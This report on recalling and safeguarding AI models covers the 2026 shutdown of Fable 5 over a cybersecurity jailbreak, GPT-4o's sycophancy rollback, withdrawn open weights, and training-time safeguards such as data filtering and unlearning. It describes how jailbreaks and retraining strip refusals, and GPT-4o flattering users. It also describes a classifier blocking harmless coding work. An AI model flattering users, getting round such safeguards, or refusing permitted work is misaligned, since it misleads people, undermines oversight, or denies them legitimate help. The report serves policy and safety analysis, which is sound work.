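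Anthropic disputed that claim by repeating the work in Amazon's report with other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models found the same weaknesses, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration of an attack, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. The company concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution.

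Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but many outsiders took a similar view. About 100 cybersecurity professionals, from companies such as Nvidia, Adobe and Google, signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), they wrote that Anthropic's strongest models are very good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that taking them away from defenders was dangerous while adversaries were advancing. One signatory, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, had reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and considered the government's response far out of proportion to it.

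The comparison with weaker models shows that the results in Amazon's report did not require Fable 5. It is less informative about what a skilled attacker might have achieved with the same technique on harder targets, where Fable 5 would differ from Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says the technique gave no access to abilities that weaker models lack, while the administration said it did. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case, because it named the models that could do the same work and the government produced no comparable example of something that only Fable 5 could do.

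The government's procedure also drew criticism. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He said the order had not gone through interagency review and that none was required. S&P Global (2026) reports that members of both parties questioned the agency's approach, and that the committee's senior Democrat objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. A person familiar with the episode told Axios that the procedure amounted to a licensing regime, since no company would now defy the White House.

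But Anthropic had made its own position harder to defend by warning for months that models of this class were dangerous, then releasing Fable 5 before the government had set up the voluntary review process that a presidential order of 2 June called for. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* discusses the view that these warnings were marketing that invited the intervention, though it also describes the intervention as an attempt to bring AI under state control. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the intervention by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the problem. However, a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

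The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes a more basic argument against the company. If a model is safe to release only because of its safeguards, and those safeguards are easy to bypass, the risk could be large enough that a government would step in if any other technology posed it. Anthropic accepts the first half of this argument but denies that anyone had bypassed the safeguards in a way that mattered.

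Anthropic could have shut Fable 5 down on Thursday, but it judged the fault to be minor. It may have been right, but a company that has just launched a major product is a poor judge of whether a fault is minor. Anthropic and the government had not agreed in advance on what should trigger a correction, so they argued about it by phone against a 90-minute deadline. O'Brien and colleagues recommend preparing for this kind of decision in advance.

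### The repair and its cost

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

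An attacker who keeps trying can get past a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). Anthropic therefore also has to notice the failed attempts and close the account. The Next Web reports that the company had required customers' data to be stored for 30 days for this purpose, overriding agreements under which it had kept none.

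The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, especially in ordinary coding and debugging. Looking for a weakness in a program is much the same work whether the person wants to fix it or exploit it, so a classifier often cannot distinguish the two. Anthropic therefore blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Even before the new classifier, it had made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

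Because attacks are rare, even a small increase in the share of harmless requests blocked can affect many people. Suppose users send a million coding requests a day, of which 100 come from attackers. If a stricter filter stops nine more attacks but also an extra 1% of harmless requests, it blocks about 10,000 more harmless requests a day. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the nine attacks could do.

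*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints in the first days of July about blocked coding tasks and basic biology questions. Later in the year Anthropic loosened the safeguards in the next version, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that people may use this version to discover weaknesses in software, but not to write code that exploits them, and that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. So within months Anthropic was permitting much of the work it had trained the new classifier to block. It also let eligible business customers go back to having none of their data stored while it built a new monitoring system. That system leaves more of the detection to customers, because it keeps the data in their own cloud accounts and by default they do any human review.

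Restoring a model can take much longer than shutting it down. Anthropic stopped the models in under five hours but took 18 days to return Fable 5 to the public. Those 18 days included negotiations and government testing as well as technical work. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington on the first weekend and that the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that when the partial return came on 26 June, it was still unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

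The period of risk also began before the order. Fable 5 had been available to the public for more than three days when Anthropic switched it off, and a full day had passed since Amazon alerted the government. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, an attacker who found it on the first day would have had plenty of time to use it.

### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. In early July Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no practical concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four scores:

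- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level, and may then raise it but not lower it. They might raise it if nobody can fix the fault soon. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

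That rule makes the rating depend on what other models can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else would have been serious. Today the same behaviour would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Similarly, if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, Amazon's technique would score at or near zero. The government would presumably have scored it much higher, since it believed that the technique unlocked abilities other models lacked. With the scale, the two sides could have seen where they disagreed, but somebody would still have had to run tests to settle the matter.

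CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each one, try it on other companies' models and rate it. The proposed criteria overlap with Anthropic's but also include depth, which is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also when a model carries out long tasks by itself. The rating would guide the response, which could range from patching the jailbreak, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off the public. This is better than leaving the rating to the company that sells the model, though the government would need enough skilled staff to finish the tests in hours or days.

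Any such system also depends on people reporting what they find. Anthropic set up a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It allows researchers to publish their findings after agreeing on the timing, and to warn other companies with the same weakness. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises this openness but notes that the programme pays nothing and does not cover jailbreaks related to biological or chemical weapons. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

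### The rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI corrected an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without being ordered to and with no attacker involved. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

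The fault came from the way OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal favoured agreeable answers and weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI had made other changes at the same time, including to how the model used memories about each user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company thinks the combination may have caused the problem.

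OpenAI missed several chances to catch it. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required before release measured it. The update did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But the trial had the same weakness as the training, since both relied on what users liked. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let such concerns block a release even when the numbers look good.

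The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could tell from users' reactions that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The rollback ended about five days after the release began.

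| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | GPT-4o update, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 9 June | 24–25 April |
| How the fault came to light | Amazon's researchers reported it | OpenAI monitored early use and feedback |
| First correction | Full shutdown on 12 June | New system prompt late on 27 April |
| Time to remove the faulty version | 4 hours 38 minutes from the order | About 24 hours from the start of the rollback |
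| Lasting remedy | New classifier | Return to the previous version |
| Interruption for users | 18 days for Fable 5 | None |

OpenAI took longer to remove its faulty version than Anthropic did, but its users had a working model throughout because it could restore a recent version of the same model that behaved better. Anthropic had no earlier version of Fable 5 to restore and could only direct people to the weaker Opus 4.8. OpenAI also agreed that its model was faulty, so it did not have to negotiate with anyone. Its rollback did not fully fix the sycophancy, though. OpenAI described the restored version only as more balanced, and its staff had worried about sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update made it worse.

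### What remains after a shutdown

Switching off a model does not undo what it has already produced. During early testing, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Taking the model offline left that code unchanged, including any mistakes. The same applies to an attacker's saved list of software weaknesses, or to a decision someone made after GPT-4o encouraged it. Correcting these requires finding and telling the people affected, which a rollback does not do. Saved outputs can also help someone train another model. Anthropic says that organised groups use thousands of fake accounts to collect answers for this purpose, and that the resulting models may lack adequate safeguards.

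A shutdown would not affect a stolen copy of the model, and neither would the new classifier, which runs outside the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a thief who stole the public version's weights would also get the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted organisations.

The most immediate limit on a shutdown's effect is the availability of other models. Anthropic's other models stayed online during the suspension, as did GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and some customers moved their work to competitors within days. If Anthropic is right that all of these models could do what Amazon had reported, the shutdown removed almost none of the danger that prompted it. An administration official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set. If so, the shutdown removed a unique threat, but only until a competitor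 caught up. The government seems to have expected competitors to catch up, since it also pressed OpenAI to limit the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, as Wingrove and Metz report. It could press OpenAI because OpenAI is an American company that hosts its models. The security professionals' open letter noted that people in their field were also already auditing software with open models, which can't be recalled once downloaded.

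## Attempts to withdraw published weights

Developers have tried several times to withdraw published weights, but each time copies stayed in circulation. Microsoft deleted one language model within hours of publishing it, yet people were still downloading it more than two years later. The developer usually deleted its own copy but didn't try to have other copies removed, so it remains unclear what developers, download sites and cloud companies could achieve if they worked together.

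| Model | Time before removal | Action | Where copies remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Over two weeks from leak to takedown notice | GitHub disabled 403 repositories at Meta's request, March 2023 | Torrents |
| WizardLM-2 | A few hours | Microsoft deleted the weights, April 2024 | Hugging Face, commercial hosts |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Nearly two years | Runway deleted the weights, August 2024 | Hugging Face, commercial hosts |
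| VibeVoice, larger version | About ten days | Microsoft disabled the download, September 2025 | Hugging Face |
| Gemma | Google never removed the weights | Google closed access through AI Studio, autumn 2025 | Official downloads, other companies' apps |

### What happened in each case

In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA only to researchers whom it approved case by case. Early in March somebody leaked the model by posting a download link on the message board 4chan, and within days anyone could get the weights through various torrents, as CyberScoop reported. A torrent lets people share files without a central server. Each person who downloads the file also sends pieces of it to others, so it remains available as long as some of them keep sharing.

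On 20 March a company acting for Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. The notice targeted llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the model. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) alleged that most copies of the repository also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The removals had no effect on the torrents, which ran between users' own computers. If an uploader objects to a removal, GitHub restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the complainant goes to court, according to its *Guide to submitting a DMCA takedown notice*.

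Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 much faster. Its research lab in Asia published the language model on 15 April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. The researchers had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. The board checks, for example, whether a model will create violent or disturbing content, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*.

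Several people downloaded the model in those few hours and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for its customers, had just launched its own copy. It kept the model available and published its own *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. In July 2026 one re-upload still had 9,808 downloads a month, according to Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page. Other commercial hosts also kept offering the model. Novita AI advertised it under Microsoft's name in *microsoft/wizardlm-2-8x22b* in October 2025, and Featherless' *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) was still online in May 2026. Microsoft had pulled the model because nobody had run the toxicity test, so the fact that copies survived is not evidence that they did harm.

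In 2022 the New York company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. In December 2023 a Stanford report found that LAION, a database of image links used to train such models, included links to sexual images of children. LAION's owners took the database offline at once and released a cleaned version eight months later. Cleaning the database did not change models already trained on it, and the report's author, David Thiel, called for "tainted models" to be withdrawn. Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, days after a researcher at Berkeley asked why it was still there, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway said it had planned to retire research models it no longer maintained.

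By 7 September a volunteer account had put a copy on the same site. In November 2025 Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 2.36 million downloads for it. DeepInfra still offered the model as an online service a year after the removal (*stable-diffusion-v1-5*), and Apple still had a version on Hugging Face converted for its own devices (*coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*). People who looked for the model in the old place met only a small obstacle. In July 2025 a user named aki0327 asked Hugging Face's forum for help with an error message (*runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*), and another user replied with the address of a repository that had the same content.

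Microsoft withdrew another model, VibeVoice, in September 2025. It turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers, and it can imitate a person's voice from a sample recording. Microsoft published it on 25 August. On 5 September, Microsoft announced in the log of its *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had found people using the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code. GitCode's *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of the model's documentation, shows that Microsoft also disabled the official download of the larger version's weights but kept the smaller version available. The smaller version was still on Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page in August 2026.

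The larger version also remained available. Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models* traces its copy to a user who uploaded the weights on 4 September, a day before Microsoft's announcement. Nearly a year later, people were still repackaging it. Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, for example, adapted it to a popular software library and included instructions for cloning a voice.

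In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of open models, had invented a sexual assault allegation against her, with links to news articles that did not exist. Google replied that it had built Gemma for developers and researchers and did not mean it to answer factual questions, as Fortune's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025) reports. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models, but did not try to withdraw the weights. Developers could still download Gemma or use it through an API, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*.

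Senator Marsha Blackburn was not satisfied and sent Google a follow-up letter, quoted in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). She puts Gemma's downloads at more than 200 million, points out that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of apps, and demands that Google shut its models down until it can control them. Google could have closed its API, but it could not have shut down the downloaded copies. Still, removing Gemma from AI Studio probably achieved more than Blackburn allows. AI Studio was the easiest place to use Gemma, and someone who types a question into a website is more likely to believe the answer than an engineer testing the weights.

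Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks that year. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. Many were still there in November.

### How the copies survive

Anyone who saved a copy of the weights before a withdrawal can make them public again by uploading it. A second Hugging Face page titled *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, for instance, holds a duplicate of an earlier re-upload of Microsoft's file, and deleting that re-upload would not remove the duplicate.

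The licence often makes it legal to keep sharing withdrawn weights. WizardLM-2 was released under the Apache 2.0 licence and VibeVoice under the MIT licence, both of which let anyone redistribute the files. Under the Apache licence's terms, the copyright grant is also irrevocable. The person behind *VibeVoice 7B* on Hugging Face relied on the licence and invited any rights holder who read it differently to file a copyright complaint. Meta was in a stronger legal position with LLaMA because it had never given the public permission to share the weights.

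Google kept more formal control over Gemma by writing its own licence, the *Gemma Terms of Use*. The terms apply wherever a person obtained the model, and they define distribution to include running it as an online service for others. Google may therefore have a legal claim against someone who breaks the terms, if it can identify that person.

Users also change the files by compressing them. Developers usually store each parameter of a large model in 16 bits, and users can reduce this to 8, 4 or even 2 bits, losing some quality with each reduction. The full weights of WizardLM-2 take up about 280 gigabytes. *WizardLM-2-8x22B-4bit*, on Hugging Face, consists of 15 files of up to 5.35 gigabytes each, or at most about 80 gigabytes in total. *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF*, also on Hugging Face, includes a range of versions down to 2 bits.

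Compression makes copies harder to find as well as easier to run. A site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. But compressing a file changes its hash, so a site that blocked every exact copy of WizardLM-2 by hash would still let the compressed versions through.

Hashes also help people who want copies. A stranger may have tampered with the weights they share, which would make an official source valuable. But if the original hash is public, the downloader can check the file without trusting the supplier. The uploader of *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* on Hugging Face points to a copy of Runway's file that passes this check.

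Pirate Face, a website active in 2026, combines such checks with torrents. A popular model could stay available there even if Hugging Face and GitHub both removed every copy they could find. The site exaggerates when it advertises models that nobody can ever take down, because a torrent stops working when the last person stops sharing it, and authorities can block the website that lists it.

### Whether a partial withdrawal still helps

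MacCarthy's comparison with gun control suggests that withdrawing a model's weights may be worthwhile even if many copies remain, because each extra step needed to get one makes some casual users give up.

The benefit of this friction depends on the harm. Suppose 900 casual users and 100 determined ones want to misuse a model. If removing it from the main download site makes half of the casual users give up, the number of misusers falls by 45%. That is a large benefit for fake nude images, where each user harms a few people. It may help very little with biological weapons, because a single success could be catastrophic and all 100 determined users still have access.

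Casual users depend on skilled people to upload versions of models without safeguards, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. A download site can't stop people from making these versions, but it can remove the uploads. It would have to keep looking for new ones.

Such a policy is more practical because downloads are concentrated on one site. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and Stan (2026, *Hugging Face CEO*) reports that Chinese models account for 41% of its downloads. A US-based platform can therefore restrict an important source of models developed in China. But people also find and download models on GitHub and ModelScope, according to Z.AI and Concordia AI, which warn that use restrictions often get lost when people re-upload modified versions.

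In 2025 Civitai, a site for image generators, banned models designed to imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. Users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The ban did not remove these models from circulation. It may have reduced their use if fewer people found them on Hugging Face, but nobody can tell from the number of re-uploads alone.

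The withdrawals by Microsoft and Runway are weak tests of friction because so many copies stayed on the original host site. A person looking for Stable Diffusion 1.5 could find it on another page of the same site, without a torrent program or a contact on a criminal forum. A serious test would require the site to remove re-uploads and compressed versions, and companies that run models for customers to stop offering the withdrawn model. GitHub's response to Meta shows that a platform can act against hundreds of repositories at once, but those repositories were openly linked to the one in the complaint. Independent re-uploads under new names would be harder to find.

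### How much protection large models offer

Most people do not have the hardware to run the largest open-weight models. The memory needed for the weights, in gigabytes, is roughly the number of parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Running the model takes some more memory.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice, larger version | 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB |
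| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 141 billion | 282 GB | 71 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 377 GB |
| Inkling | 952 billion | 1,904 GB | 476 GB |

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top graphics card for home computers, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Even at 4 bits per weight, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in the summer of 2026, would need 12 of these cards just to hold its weights. By contrast, the 8-bit version of VibeVoice in Hugging Face's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp* ran on one card in a test by the person who compressed it, using about 13.3 gigabytes at its peak.

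Friction could therefore be much stronger for the largest models, which need expensive hardware, if the companies that run them or rent out the hardware refuse to support withdrawn models. Z.AI and Concordia AI expect misuse of models this size to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. But hosts do not always refuse. WizardLM-2, which is also too large for an ordinary home computer, remained available from commercial hosts long after Microsoft withdrew it.

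A large model is also easier to keep than to run. GLM-5.2 at 4 bits fits on an ordinary hard disk. Someone could save it before a withdrawal and later rent enough computing power to run it, perhaps in a country where nobody objects. Many people are willing to download very large files. GLM-5.2 had 513,000 downloads in its first month, according to *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026), though a 3.3-billion-parameter model for reading documents had 1.85 million over a similar period. These figures do not show how many people ran either model, because one company's computers may download the same file many times and some people never use what they download.

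### What nobody has counted

No one has published a count of a model's live copies before and after a withdrawal. Copies can survive a withdrawal even if it reduces the model's use. WizardLM-2 still had 9,808 monthly downloads after Microsoft withdrew it, so the withdrawal was incomplete, but it is unclear whether it was partially effective. Downloads might have been ten times higher if Microsoft had left the model up, or about the same. Even without a withdrawal, a language model from 2024 would have lost most of its users to newer ones by 2026.

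Before the removal, researchers conducting a useful study would record the model's downloads, the number of public copies, the companies offering it as a service and the number of people sharing it by torrent. They would repeat the count after a week, a month and a year, and compare the results with those for a similar model that nobody had withdrawn. Matching hashes would identify exact copies. Researchers could use the methods that Z.AI and Concordia AI describe to infer which original an altered copy came from, although people can defeat these methods with some effort.

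Even this would miss copies on private machines. To measure harm, researchers would also need evidence of misuse, such as police records of fake images traceable to a particular model. Hugging Face is in the best position to begin, because it has the download logs and knows when each copy appeared.

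## Protections built in before weights are published

Because attempts to withdraw weights have failed, a developer that wants to publish them has to build in any protection beforehand. Casper and colleagues think enough further training can undo any safeguard. If so, a safeguard's strength depends on how much training an attacker needs to undo it. Most safeguards take between a few dozen and a few hundred training steps to undo, each a small adjustment of the weights. Researchers have raised this to at least 10,000 steps by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, but only for small models and one subject.

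### Why refusals are shallow

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it processes trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and learns to predict the next one. The developer then uses a much smaller set of examples to train it to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This later training mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge itself in place. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that called the result a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

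Retraining removes a model's refusals quickly because it only has to reverse a small change. An attacker would need good material and a lot of computing power to teach a model virology from nothing, but if the model already learned the subject in pretraining, a little training is enough to make it answer virology questions again. Companies that adapt a model for innocent purposes can weaken its refusals by accident for the same reason.

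### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose specific knowledge. A leading method, circuit breaking, alters the patterns of numbers that each layer of the model's network passes to the next as it processes text. Using one collection of harmless text and another of dangerous text, the developer trains the model to keep these patterns the same for the harmless text but make them unrelated to the originals for the dangerous text, so that later layers have nothing useful to work on.

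In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attack that retrains or otherwise alters the model, measures how much of the dangerous ability returns, and adjusts the weights so that the same attack would recover less next time. After many rounds, an attack should in theory take more effort than it is worth, but the results have been disappointing. Tests of one prominent method, TAR, found that it still gave weak protection against retraining and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. *Deep Ignorance* left TAR out of its comparison because the team considered it too resource-intensive and delicate. It instead used a related method that combines circuit breaking with simulated attacks on the model's internal patterns.

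One of the team's experiments suggests why unlearning fails. The researchers took a model whose knowledge of dangerous biology had been suppressed by circuit breaking, and trained it further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The safeguard quickly stopped working, which means an attacker would not have needed dangerous texts to remove it. General articles could hardly have taught the model specialist biology in that time, so the knowledge was probably in the weights all along.

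### Leaving the knowledge out

The same team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried to stop a model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. It trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text, but filtered the training data for only some of them.

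The filter looked for biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. It first searched documents for keywords such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to be flagged and went straight into the training data. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped this check and removed every flagged document, between 8% and 10% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

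The team tested what the models had learned by asking them harmless questions about neighbouring topics, such as the properties of certain viruses. Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. On the standard set of questions, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random. The team therefore dropped every question that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version of the test, in which models never saw the possible answers side by side.

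The team then attacked its own models by retraining them on 305 million tokens of text about the subjects filtered out of their training data. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards had failed after less than a tenth as much retraining. Training on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models. They did worse against an attack on their internal patterns, which was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but not on the harder version of the questions.

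This durability seems to have come with little loss of other abilities, since the filtered models did no worse on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. But the strict filter also removed many harmless documents, so a filtered model may be less useful to people who work in the filtered field.

The attack took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's data centre chips. It used 305 million tokens, roughly one for every 1,800 of the 550 billion in the original training. A well-funded group could go much further, so the experiment shows the minimum effort such an attack would take. That effort is small for a government or a large criminal organisation, but much more than most people who download a model would bother with.

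A bigger weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information when someone supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. With the relevant summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, much as the unfiltered ones did. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

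The researchers argue that if a model can find the missing information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model adds little danger. This is convincing when the answer is in a single paper. The argument is weaker when someone has to find 50 papers, judge which ones matter and combine them, because a capable model might be able to do that for a novice who can't.

The team also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false knowledge. It had another AI model rewrite biology texts to include errors, then mixed the results into the training data. Adding the false texts worked no better than filtering alone, and it often increased the models' scores on the dangerous topics. The researchers suspect that the false texts still made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the test.

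It is unclear how well these results carry over to the largest models. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were weak even for their size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half the standard questions. Casper and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each document, so the few dangerous texts a filter misses may matter more. Models can also combine facts from separate harmless documents into knowledge that none of them contains.

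### Filtering out hacking skills

Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies available by early 2026 that filtering can durably remove knowledge of a whole scientific field, but is much less effective at removing general tendencies, such as toxic language, or knowledge of narrow scientific topics. They leave open whether it can remove an ability that overlaps heavily with a useful one, as hacking does with defensive security work.

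Two Chinese developers tried this in the autumn of 2026 with models far larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with around 3 trillion parameters, and from the exercises it used in later training, but kept general programming. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The filtered model still did better than Moonshot's previous model.

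Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4, which it released as an open model on 4 November. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company filtered out material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing, but kept material it considered defensive.

Moonshot's figures suggest that filtering reduces hacking ability much less than it reduces knowledge of biology. This is to be expected, since finding a flaw in a program depends mostly on understanding programs, an ability Moonshot deliberately preserved. The figures also apply only to the model as Moonshot built it. An attacker who retrained it would start with a model that already programs very well and would only have to restore the missing speciality. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would push hacking ability beyond that of any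 existing model, which is more modest than making the model safe against such attackers.

### Assuming that the safeguards fail

A developer can assume that someone will remove every safeguard and ask how dangerous the model would then be, which avoids the question of how durable the safeguards are. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the method, which the company calls malicious fine-tuning. Its researchers acted as the attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

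For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning. They also let the model browse the web, so the test covered a model looking up what it did not know. For hacking, they trained the model to write and run code in capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

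OpenAI then found that, even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. Data filtering could not have justified the decision, because Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective when researchers applied it to gpt-oss.

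This is a much better test than checking whether a model refuses bad requests, because a refusal shows little about what the model can do after retraining. Few attackers in 2025 could have trained the model more skilfully than the company that built it. But the weights remain public, and someone may retrain the model in 2028 with better methods than OpenAI had.

Comparing gpt-oss with o3 can understate its risk, because OpenAI kept control over the use of o3 but not of gpt-oss. A published model that is slightly less capable than a hosted one could still be more dangerous. Comparing gpt-oss with other open models avoids this problem, but small increases in risk can still add up.

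### Release rules that take the place of recall

Some developers have set rules, based on tests like these, about when they may publish a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends stricter limits on the abilities of a model whose weights the developer intends to publish than on those of a hosted model, where monitoring and restricted access can reduce some of the danger.

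In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, the American company behind the open-weight model Inkling, proposed widening access to models in stages in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. A developer might first offer a model through a monitored interface, then let customers train it on the developer's own servers, and give vetted security teams access so that they can prepare. The developer would move to a more open stage only when the evidence supports it.

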